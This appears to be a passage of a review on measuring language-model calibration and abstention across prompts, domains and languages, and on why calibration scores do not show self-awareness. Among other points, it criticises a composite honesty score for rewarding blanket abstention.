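*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five ways of rewarding confidence, and all of them gave better calibration and discrimination when the model had first been fine-tuned to state calibrated confidence. Damani and colleagues also tried a short round of fine-tuning before their mathematics training. It lowered ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

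## Stability across prompts, subjects and languages

Damani and colleagues trained a model with a Brier reward, and it was much better calibrated on questions like those in its training than on other sets. Neither result measures the model's calibration in general, because a calibration score depends on both the model and the test. Researchers therefore have to check how much a score changes across tests before they attribute it to the model.

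### Four requirements

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies their standards to research on language models. The table shows what the four most relevant requirements would mean for an abstention threshold.

| Requirement | What a researcher would hope to find |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same questions, asked again or in other words, give a similar threshold |
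| Agreement between tests | Models that often choose "I don't know" also withdraw many answers when they can review them |
| Transfer | A threshold measured on history questions predicts abstention on medical ones |
| Separation from other traits | The measure doesn't just rank models by accuracy or by how well they follow instructions |

Repeatability is the easiest kind of stability to show. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports a perfect correlation between repeated runs of its calibration tests, but the repeats were exact copies, so they show only that the procedure is stable. Rewording the questions would be a harder test. Repeatable answers can also be misleading. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs of a questionnaire in which models described themselves, but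 the descriptions did not match the models' behaviour well.

### Traits and response biases

A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question. It can produce very repeatable scores. Suppose a model answers every item of a personality questionnaire with 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. It agrees both that it worries about things and that it stays calm. If the questionnaire had only items like the first, the model would appear consistently neurotic.

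Reversed items like the second expose the bias. A real trait moves the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while a bias moves them in the same direction. With a midpoint of 3:

trait = 3 + (mean on normal items − mean on reversed items) / 2

bias = (mean on normal items + mean on reversed items) / 2 − 3

The model that always answers 4 has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1.

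Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Depending on the trait, the correlation between the two means was −0.69 to −0.82 among people and +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Bias accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the variation between respondents, which is 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. This share would also be high if every model had the same personality, but most of the models' trait scores were near the midpoint, as one would expect if their answers depended little on the content of the items.

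Meyer and colleagues also looked at 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which were choice tasks. Across all 29 measures, the more reversed items a measure had, the less reliable it appeared for models (a correlation of −0.95). Each model's biases were stable, so a repeatability check would not have detected them. Most of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased, so the 81% to 90% figure probably overstates the problem for the leading models.

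### Tests with right answers

This argument applies only partly to factual questions, because they have right answers, which can expose a response bias as reversed items do. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of questions about invented people. It may be responding to the unfamiliar names, or it may abstain on 80% of all questions. Adding questions it can answer would distinguish these cases. d′ would then measure how well the model separates the two kinds of question, and the criterion would measure its overall tendency to abstain. Similarly, a model that always states the same confidence scores at chance on AUROC.

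One-sided scores, such as average confidence and the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, lack this protection. A fixed response habit can produce any value on them, as it can on a questionnaire with no reversed items.

Abstention research also differs from personality testing in how it treats response bias. Meyer and colleagues treat bias as a nuisance that hides the trait. But a general readiness to answer is also a response bias, and abstention research tries to measure it. This readiness can count as a disposition if it appears in several formats. A preference for whichever option comes second, by contrast, is little evidence of how cautious a model is.

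In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) looked for fixed habits in 20 models' responses to 524 questions. After most answers, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was correct. Each model's rate of keeping wrong answers was very consistent across six areas (an alpha of 0.92, where 1 is the maximum). But four models' choices contained little useful information. Qwen 80B Think kept 97% of its wrong answers, and DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw right answers and keep wrong ones. On 37% of the questions it got right, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew the answer but also bet that it was correct, so it may have misunderstood the options.

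The screen flagged three of these four models for withdrawing right answers more often than wrong ones, which is the same thing as a negative correlation between keeping an answer and being right. Their low correlations are therefore not separate confirmation that they were uninformative, although Cacioli presents them that way. Passing the screen isn't strong evidence that a model is informative either, because an artificial policy that kept 80% of answers at random also passed. The 16 models that passed had an average correlation of only 0.18.

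### Changing the prompt

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* audits 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five versions of the prompt on each of five question sets. Some models were far more sensitive to wording than others. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, accuracy differed between the best and worst of four wordings by 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 50 for Mistral 7B. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to wording.

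Wording also affected how often replies contained a readable confidence figure. With one paraphrase of the film-review prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral's replies did. An average over all prompts would have hidden this failure.

Other differences came from how researchers calculated confidence. Suppose that, for the first token of its reply, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.3, the other three options 0.1 in total, and words such as "The" 0.6. Its confidence in A is 0.3 if the researcher uses the raw probability, and 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 if only valid options count. Papers call the resulting calibration error ECE in both cases. Across 125 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average. In the worst case, the same replies gave an ECE of 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

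The audit also included a step-by-step reasoning prompt, but the grader still read only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy on a set of science questions was 14% with this prompt, compared with 80% for the others. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" raised the measured average to 76%.

Xia and colleagues tested rewording more narrowly. They changed the prompt, kept only the cases where the model's answer still meant the same, and measured how much its confidence varied:

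robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence across prompts

Most of the ten methods tested scored well on robustness. However, a method that always reports a confidence of 0.5 would be perfectly robust, so robustness means little without the earlier measure of how much confidence changes when an answer's meaning changes. Most methods did poorly on that measure.

Xia and colleagues also used a simulation to show how a test can make confidence scores look better than they are. It had 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. The confidence method used only a question's difficulty, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same score. Yet its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, because easy questions have more right answers. Good results on a mixed set of questions may therefore reflect differences in difficulty between the questions. Comparing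 several answers to the same question avoids this problem.

A prompt can also assign the model a personality. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), models told to act with low conscientiousness were less overconfident than the default in all 24 comparisons, but they were also more underconfident. A company that gives its chatbot a character may therefore unintentionally change the chatbot's calibration.

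### Offering "Unknown" as an option

The format of the reply also affects abstention. Adding one line greatly raised abstention in Moon's experiments, described under "Response to a stated threshold". In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models whether conclusions followed from given statements, first with the options "True" and "False", then with "Unknown" added. Every question had a true or false answer.

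| Model | Chose "Unknown", formal logic puzzles | Chose "Unknown", puzzles in everyday language | Chose "Unknown", four multiple-choice sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42% | 19% | 0.2% to 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 22% | 1% to 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 15% | 0.2% to 7% |

Average accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and in one reply the model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". When the experimenters asked the models the affected questions three more times, the models chose "Unknown" every time on 66% of them.

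Ling and colleagues conclude that these abstentions are partly an artifact of the prompt, because the models could often answer when the option to abstain was removed. But the models were right on only about 66% of the affected questions, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold of 75%, it would be sensible to abstain on many of those questions.

In a logic puzzle, "unknown" can mean "I don't know", but it can also mean that the statements don't settle the matter, which is a definite answer and, here, a wrong one. The models' explanations fit the second meaning. When asked to choose a reason, they chose one that concerned the question rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. This could also explain why answers to the multiple-choice questions hardly changed, since "the facts don't settle it" is rarely a plausible answer to an exam question. The experiment clearly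 shows that an extra option changes behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the models were pretending to be unsure.

### Agreement between tests

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer, including token probability, stated confidence and a "none of the above" option. Even a single method could be inconsistent. With stated confidence, 74% of the decisions about Llama 3.1 8B stayed the same when the answer options were shuffled, but most of these judged the model to know the answer. Of the questions marked unknown under at least one order, only 20% were marked unknown under both.

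Different methods agreed even less. For Mistral 7B, stated confidence and a "none of the above" option led to the same decision on 54% of exam questions, but on only 7% of questions about everyday situations. Much of this disagreement comes from the methods' different thresholds for accepting an answer. If one method accepts nearly every answer and another rejects nearly every answer, they will disagree on almost every question, even if they rank the questions identically.

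Comparing rankings avoids that problem, but the results are not much better. In Cacioli's *Atlas*, a model's AUROC on confidence ratings did not predict its AUROC on choices to keep or withdraw answers. In the newer study, 12 of the 20 models had inconsistent profiles across the choices they made before and after answering. There is little evidence yet that these tests measure one general ability, at least for discrimination.

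### New subjects

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that both calibration and discrimination vary across tasks and domains. In the audit of 15 models, for example, verbal confidence had a higher calibration error than token confidence for all five main models on hard exam questions with ten options, by 0.29 to 0.58. On the four easier question sets, the difference ranged from about −0.32 (verbal error lower) to +0.30 (verbal error higher). A researcher who tested only the exam questions might wrongly conclude that verbal confidence is always the worse measure.

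The benefit of abstaining also depends on the subject. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no questions from 11 domains. In one version it had to answer, and in another it first criticised its own answer and could then abstain. The second version reduced confident errors from 21% to 6% of all questions, but the model answered only 57%. Okutomi scored the probability of "yes" by squared error, treating an abstention as 50%.

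| Domain | Change in squared error when the model could abstain |
|---|---|
| Medical epidemiology | −0.101 |
| Social statistics | −0.099 |
| Geography and travel | −0.064 |
| Entertainment events | +0.039 |
| Literature and media | +0.049 |
| Technical standards | +0.064 |

The policy helped in the first three domains and hurt in the last three. Each domain had only 35 to 64 questions, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

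In Okutomi's title, "stable" describes a wrong answer that survives small disturbances, a narrower meaning than stability across domains. To look for such answers, Okutomi added slight noise to the inputs of three open models and measured how far their internal states moved. The states moved about as much on questions that GPT-4.1-mini had confidently got wrong as on those it had confidently got right. This is only weak evidence against the idea that confident errors are especially fragile, because the open models may not have made the same errors.

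### Other languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of language, tested 25 decision models on matching questions in 14 languages. Decision models are language models trained to give a probability for each of several options. Software can act on these probabilities directly, for example by passing a request to a person when confidence is low. For each model, the study also found the confidence threshold above which 95% of the model's English answers were right, and applied that threshold to the other languages. The table shows averages over the 25 models, with changes from English in percentage points.

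| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Growth in overconfidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
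| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. This looks like the hard-easy effect again, with language as the source of difficulty. In Tamil, the share of answers above the threshold that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%. A separate threshold for each language largely solves this, but it requires about 200 graded answers per language. Restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil also meant accepting only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English.

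Du and colleagues also estimated that language explained 42% of the variation in how much overconfidence grew, the base model 20%, and differences between models built on the same base 22%. The effect of the base model was clearest in accuracy. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7.

These figures may be too favourable, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions. On a reading test, accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% with machine translations and 94.1% with human translations of the same questions.

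The confidence that models express in words can also vary by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked models to include an expression of certainty or doubt in their answers to exam questions. GPT-4o used strong expressions of certainty in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones. Of these answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. Confident errors therefore made up about 5% of all its answers in English and 14% in Mandarin, although its overall accuracy was only 5 points lower in Mandarin.

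In Japanese, by contrast, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak ones such as "I think". That doesn't necessarily make it safer, because Japanese speakers hedge more in general, and bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. So a count of hedging words can rise without readers becoming more doubtful.

The language of a prompt affects how often models answer, even when the questions require no factual knowledge. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. The responses were repeatable enough to identify the model that gave them. But the models gave no usable answer to 17.2% of the items in English and 9.5% in Chinese, and for Kimi K2 the figures were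 34.1% and 6.5%. Some of these non-answers were refusals or formatting failures, so they don't measure abstention alone.

### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

Some researchers nevertheless combine these tendencies into a single score. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) of Şenol and colleagues is the most thorough example. It comes from the 3,000-question test described under "Changing one tendency at a time", which has 750 English questions of each type: fabricated things, recent events, obscure facts and incomplete documents. The score has three parts:

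- restraint, the share of questions on which the model abstains or hedges
- avoidance, 1 minus the share of questions that get an unhedged wrong answer
- calibration, 1 minus the ECE of the unhedged answers

EHQ = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration

Fifteen models completed the test in August 2026. The researchers left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main analysis because a third of its answers were cut off.

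| Model | Restraint | Avoidance | Calibration | EHQ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 (0.80–0.83) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.78 (0.76–0.79) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 (0.58–0.60) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 (0.50–0.52) |
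| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 (0.49–0.52) |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 (0.47–0.49) |
| Nova Pro | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 (0.46–0.48) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 (0.43–0.46) |
| Nova Micro | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.41 (0.40–0.43) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 (0.40–0.42) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.41 (0.39–0.42) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 (0.31–0.32) |

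When the researchers restored the missing values to the documents and asked 259 of the questions again, the models answered 99.2% correctly, so the differences don't come from an inability to read or follow instructions. In all four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the newer model had a higher EHQ, by 0.05 on average. Four pairs are too few to reach the usual level of statistical significance, even when all of them show the same result.

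Because restraint and avoidance overlap by construction, differing only by the share of unhedged right answers, the formula is equivalent to:

EHQ = 0.75 × restraint + 0.45 × share of unhedged right answers + 0.25 × calibration

This strongly rewards blanket caution. A model that abstained on 2,999 questions and gave one wrong answer with 50% confidence would score about 0.87, higher than any real model in the table. Abstaining is usually correct because the questions are supposed to be ones the model can't answer, but the score can't distinguish a model that recognizes such questions from one that abstains on everything. The restored documents provide a check for one question type, but the other three have no matching set of answerable questions.

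Calibration did not reliably vary with restraint, so models with the same total score can differ on both. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 31B both score 0.51, but Gemma is more restrained and Maverick is much better calibrated. If restraint and calibration counted equally, Maverick would lead by 0.52 to 0.41. Şenol and colleagues chose their weights before seeing the results, based on their judgement of which errors do most harm, and a hospital might reasonably choose different ones.

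The total also hides differences between question types. Scores on fabricated things, recent events and obscure facts correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.95, so restraint seems to transfer quite well between them. Scores on the incomplete documents barely correlated with the rest (−0.21 to 0.02), though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Nova Pro ranked tenth on fabricated things and first on incomplete documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first and eleventh respectively. A company that wants a model to answer questions about company files should test it directly on that task.

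The intervals understate the uncertainty because they cover only the choice of questions, not errors in grading. They extend about 0.01 to either side. Compared with human labels for 560 of the replies, the automatic rules put restraint too low by 0.14 on average and avoidance too low by 0.15, which together would lower the EHQ by about 0.11. The rules were also more favourable to Claude's replies, by 0.12 on restraint. That can't explain Claude's whole lead, because the lowest restraint among the Claude models was 0.16 above the highest among the others, and the four Claude models still took the top four places with the human labels.

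The EHQ is therefore good evidence that these Claude models made fewer outright false statements on this test, but it does little to show that honesty is a general trait that one number could measure.

### What a defensible claim looks like

A claim about a model's disposition should give a separate figure for each tendency and each type of question, and it should state the test conditions. "GPT-5.4-mini is epistemically dishonest" includes no figures or conditions. A better claim would be that in August 2026, at temperature 0 and without tools, GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on 28% of 3,000 English questions that it probably couldn't answer (95% interval roughly 26% to 30%), according to rules that tended to undercount such replies. It would add that the model's calibration on the unhedged answers was 0.63, with confidence requested in a second prompt.

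An uncertainty interval should include every source of variation that the claim covers. When Mistral 7B judged 500 film reviews with one prompt, the choice of reviews made its accuracy uncertain by at most about 4 percentage points either way. That interval is fine for a claim about that prompt, but other wordings changed the result by up to 50 points. For a claim about prompts in general, researchers need to sample many wordings and include the variation between them in the interval. Likewise, claims about subjects or languages in general require sampling many subjects or languages and including the variation between them.

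A claim about a model need not include conditions that tests have shown to make little difference. In Ling and colleagues' experiments, moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list of options changed abstention by at most 4.1 points, so a rough claim about those models could leave out its position but would still have to include the fact that the option was available.

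## From behaviour to self-knowledge

The claim that GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on 28% of a set of questions is only about behaviour. Some people read more into such results and treat them as evidence that a model knows itself, or even that it is aware. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model's confidence tracks its accuracy.
2. A system can track its own accuracy only by monitoring its own states.
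3. Monitoring one's own states is a form of awareness.

Confidence tracks accuracy for some models on some tasks. The best of the 33 models in Cacioli's *Atlas* had an AUROC of about 0.8. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of six leading models, found a correlation of only 0.12 between stated confidence and correctness for Claude Fable 5, and negative correlations for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. Stated confidence was much more useful for identifying the model than for predicting whether its answer was right. The argument therefore applies, at best, to certain models under certain conditions.

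### Difficulty that every model shares

A system can also track accuracy without monitoring itself. Suppose that every model answers 90% of questions about capital cities correctly and 30% of questions about minor awards. A program that reports 0.9 confidence for capitals and 0.3 for awards is perfectly calibrated for all the models. If half the questions are about capitals and half about awards, its AUROC is 0.81, about the same as that of the best model in the *Atlas*. Yet the program only sorts questions by topic and has no access to any model's states.

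*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence in its own response from a problem's difficulty for a population of models. The two are often correlated, so good calibration alone can't show that a model's confidence contains anything specific to that model. In Moon's threshold experiments, using an estimate based on the question to decide when to abstain would have withheld fewer right answers than OLMo 3's own decisions did, at the same abstention rate.

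Researchers test whether a model predicts its own errors better than an outsider does. The outsider can be another model, or a predictor trained on another model's results or internal states. If the model's confidence reflects only how hard a question is for models in general, rather than self-monitoring, the outsider should do just as well.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this control in *Looking Inward* to study behaviour in general. One question gave a model the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write, without letting it write the continuation first. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The main tests used six datasets not used in training.

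| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether hints or challenges sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Greater general ability can't explain the results for short replies, because each model predicted its own replies better than the other model could. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But models had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would change their answers. For longer outputs, such as a film review, they did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour.

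Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its reply internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the advantage appeared only for short replies. It would also limit what the method can reveal about errors, since simulating an answer shows what the model would say but not whether it is true.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another possibility, that models may predict themselves best only because they predict similar models best and every model is most similar to itself. The study compared models' explicit judgements about language with the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than similarity would predict. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models did no better than chance, or than other models,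 at judging whether their own text came from a high or low temperature setting.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite for explanations. Outside models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanation of an answer than from another model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

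### Predicting one's own errors

The argument from calibration is about errors, and models' advantage in predicting their own errors is smaller and harder to find. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked equally well.

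They also trained a small model on the records of eight models. It predicted each model's errors better than a version trained on the same total amount of data from that model alone, with an average gain of 0.041 in AUROC. Much of what predicts one model's errors therefore predicts other models' errors too.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve particular problems. When one model said yes and another said no, their answers barely predicted which would do better. The average correlation was 0.04 on general-knowledge questions, and it vanished between models of similar accuracy. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but reasoning models were often solving the problem before they rated their chances.

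In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgements did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 using the average judgement and 0.62 using its own. But averaging over many models also removes noise, so a model's own judgement may still add information.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that agreement between models can hide a real advantage that a model's own internal states have in predicting whether it will answer correctly. They trained probes on the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On about 80% of factual questions, any two models were either both right or both wrong. Over all questions, a model's own states were usually no more informative than another model's.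 But on the factual questions where only one of two models was right, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, which appeared in all nine comparisons. They had no advantage in mathematics.

Testing only on cases where the models disagree puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because anything its internal states reveal about its own success is misleading about the other model's. But this disadvantage exists only if internal states carry information specific to one model, so they do seem to carry some for factual questions.

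A model may have to start answering before information about its own accuracy becomes available. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models that process images to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task. The predictions of 26 open models identified the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, while other models' average accuracy identified it 94% of the time. With other models' accuracy controlled for, the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.12, with an interval that included zero. The probabilities that the models gave to their answers on just five ungraded questions of each kind correlated more strongly with actual accuracy, at 0.26.

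However, information specific to one model can come from its past record rather than from introspection. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) held shared difficulty constant and found that a model's record of past attempts still helped predict its errors, while another model's record did not. Anyone with the record can use it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted models' behaviour from their measured histories better than the models themselves did from the same histories (average correlations of 0.28 and 0.19).

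Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' actual accuracy, which an outside observer could also learn from past results. On more distant topics, the predictions tracked how strongly the model favoured one option, even when that option was wrong. A system can therefore predict its accuracy without monitoring its own states, and monitoring them does not guarantee that its predictions will be accurate.

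### Internal signals that drive behaviour

The best evidence that models use an internal confidence signal is the steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The study controlled for difficulty, topic and closeness to Wikipedia text, which makes several simpler explanations less likely. At the end of the question, Gemma's internal states contained almost no information about its confidence. Once Gemma had processed the answer options, they accounted for up to 58% of the variation in token confidence, so the wording of the question alone is unlikely to explain the signal.

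These controls are incomplete. The ten numbers representing topic and wording captured only 23% of the variation between questions and didn't cover the wording of the answer options. The difficulty scores came from GPT-4o, so for the other models, controlling for them partly tests whether a model's own confidence predicts its abstentions better than another model's judgement does. A closer test would check whether another model's confidence predicts the abstentions as well as the model's own does.

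A model may also use an internal signal without monitoring it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the system must represent those states as states, not just respond to them. A model also relies on its internal states when it judges whether a film review is positive, but that is not normally called introspection.

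Singh and colleagues also tested whether four open models could detect when an experimenter had altered their internal activity. The models often reported an alteration when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. They seemed able to detect that something was unusual, but not where it came from.

### Monitoring and experience

Whether a system that monitors itself is also aware of itself depends on which of two meanings "awareness" has. In one sense, a system is aware of something if it registers the information and uses it. A thermostat is aware of the room's temperature in this sense, and if it also shows a low-battery warning, it monitors one of its own states. "Awareness" can also mean felt experience, and few people think that even a thermostat with an accurate warning feels its battery running down.

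If "awareness" just means this function, the step is true by definition, but it shows only that the model has a useful internal signal. If "awareness" means experience, the argument also needs a premise about which functions produce experience. Some theories of mind include such a premise, but calibration scores don't test it. Even a meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1, the ideal value, means only that the model's confidence makes full use of the evidence behind its answers.

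Many researchers limit their claims accordingly. Servajean and Servajean put "(some aspects of)" in their title and define metacognitive sensitivity as how well confidence ratings distinguish right responses from wrong ones. Şenol and colleagues call their measure "non-cognitive" and make no claim about an internal capacity for self-knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues describe a functional link between confidence and abstention, and say their results are consistent with a separate process of self-evaluation but don't establish one. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing.

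*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six models could tell words they had produced from words the user had supplied. When tested immediately, the models recognised their own words every time, which the paper attributes to simple retrieval from the conversation. After a delay, they recognised about 48% of them, and their confidence no longer depended on whether they were right. These are useful results about memory for sources, but "AI self-awareness", one of the paper's keywords, is a misleading name for them because it suggests more than the scores support.

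### The same caution in reverse

Poor calibration doesn't show that a model lacks awareness. People are conscious, yet they tend to be overconfident on hard questions. A patient who confabulates can be certain of something false about his own marriage, and we don't conclude that he has no experiences. A model's failure to judge its own answers better than an outsider would not show a lack of awareness either, since people sometimes judge their own memory from shallow cues such as familiarity, as Singh and colleagues point out.

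Training can also change the scores without showing whether a model has self-knowledge. In the experiment by Yax and colleagues, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.04 before training, when the models stated their confidence, and 0.73 afterwards, when a trained probe supplied it. The training added a small set of weights, and with these in place the network could no longer answer the questions. If the correlation measured awareness, adding the weights would have made the system far more aware while removing its ability to do the task.

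Calibration can improve even if the model doesn't change at all, because a three-line lookup table can correct its confidence figures afterwards.

### What the behavioural reading keeps and gives up

Researchers can treat calibration, abstention and confabulation purely as behaviour without losing any of the measurements or their practical uses. A hospital can still choose an abstention threshold, and a developer can still test whether a new model invents fewer answers. Researchers can also keep a modest notion of self-knowledge, because they can measure whether a model predicts its own errors better than an outsider does.

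These scores do not support conclusions about a model's experience. Binder and colleagues hope that introspective models might one day report on their own feelings or desires, which could bear on their moral status. A low calibration error is not such a report and would not show whether such a report was true.

The behavioural reading also does not fully explain a model's scores. Two models can have the same scores even if one relies on how hard a topic usually is and the other on how strongly it favours an answer. Users might notice the difference only when the questions change.
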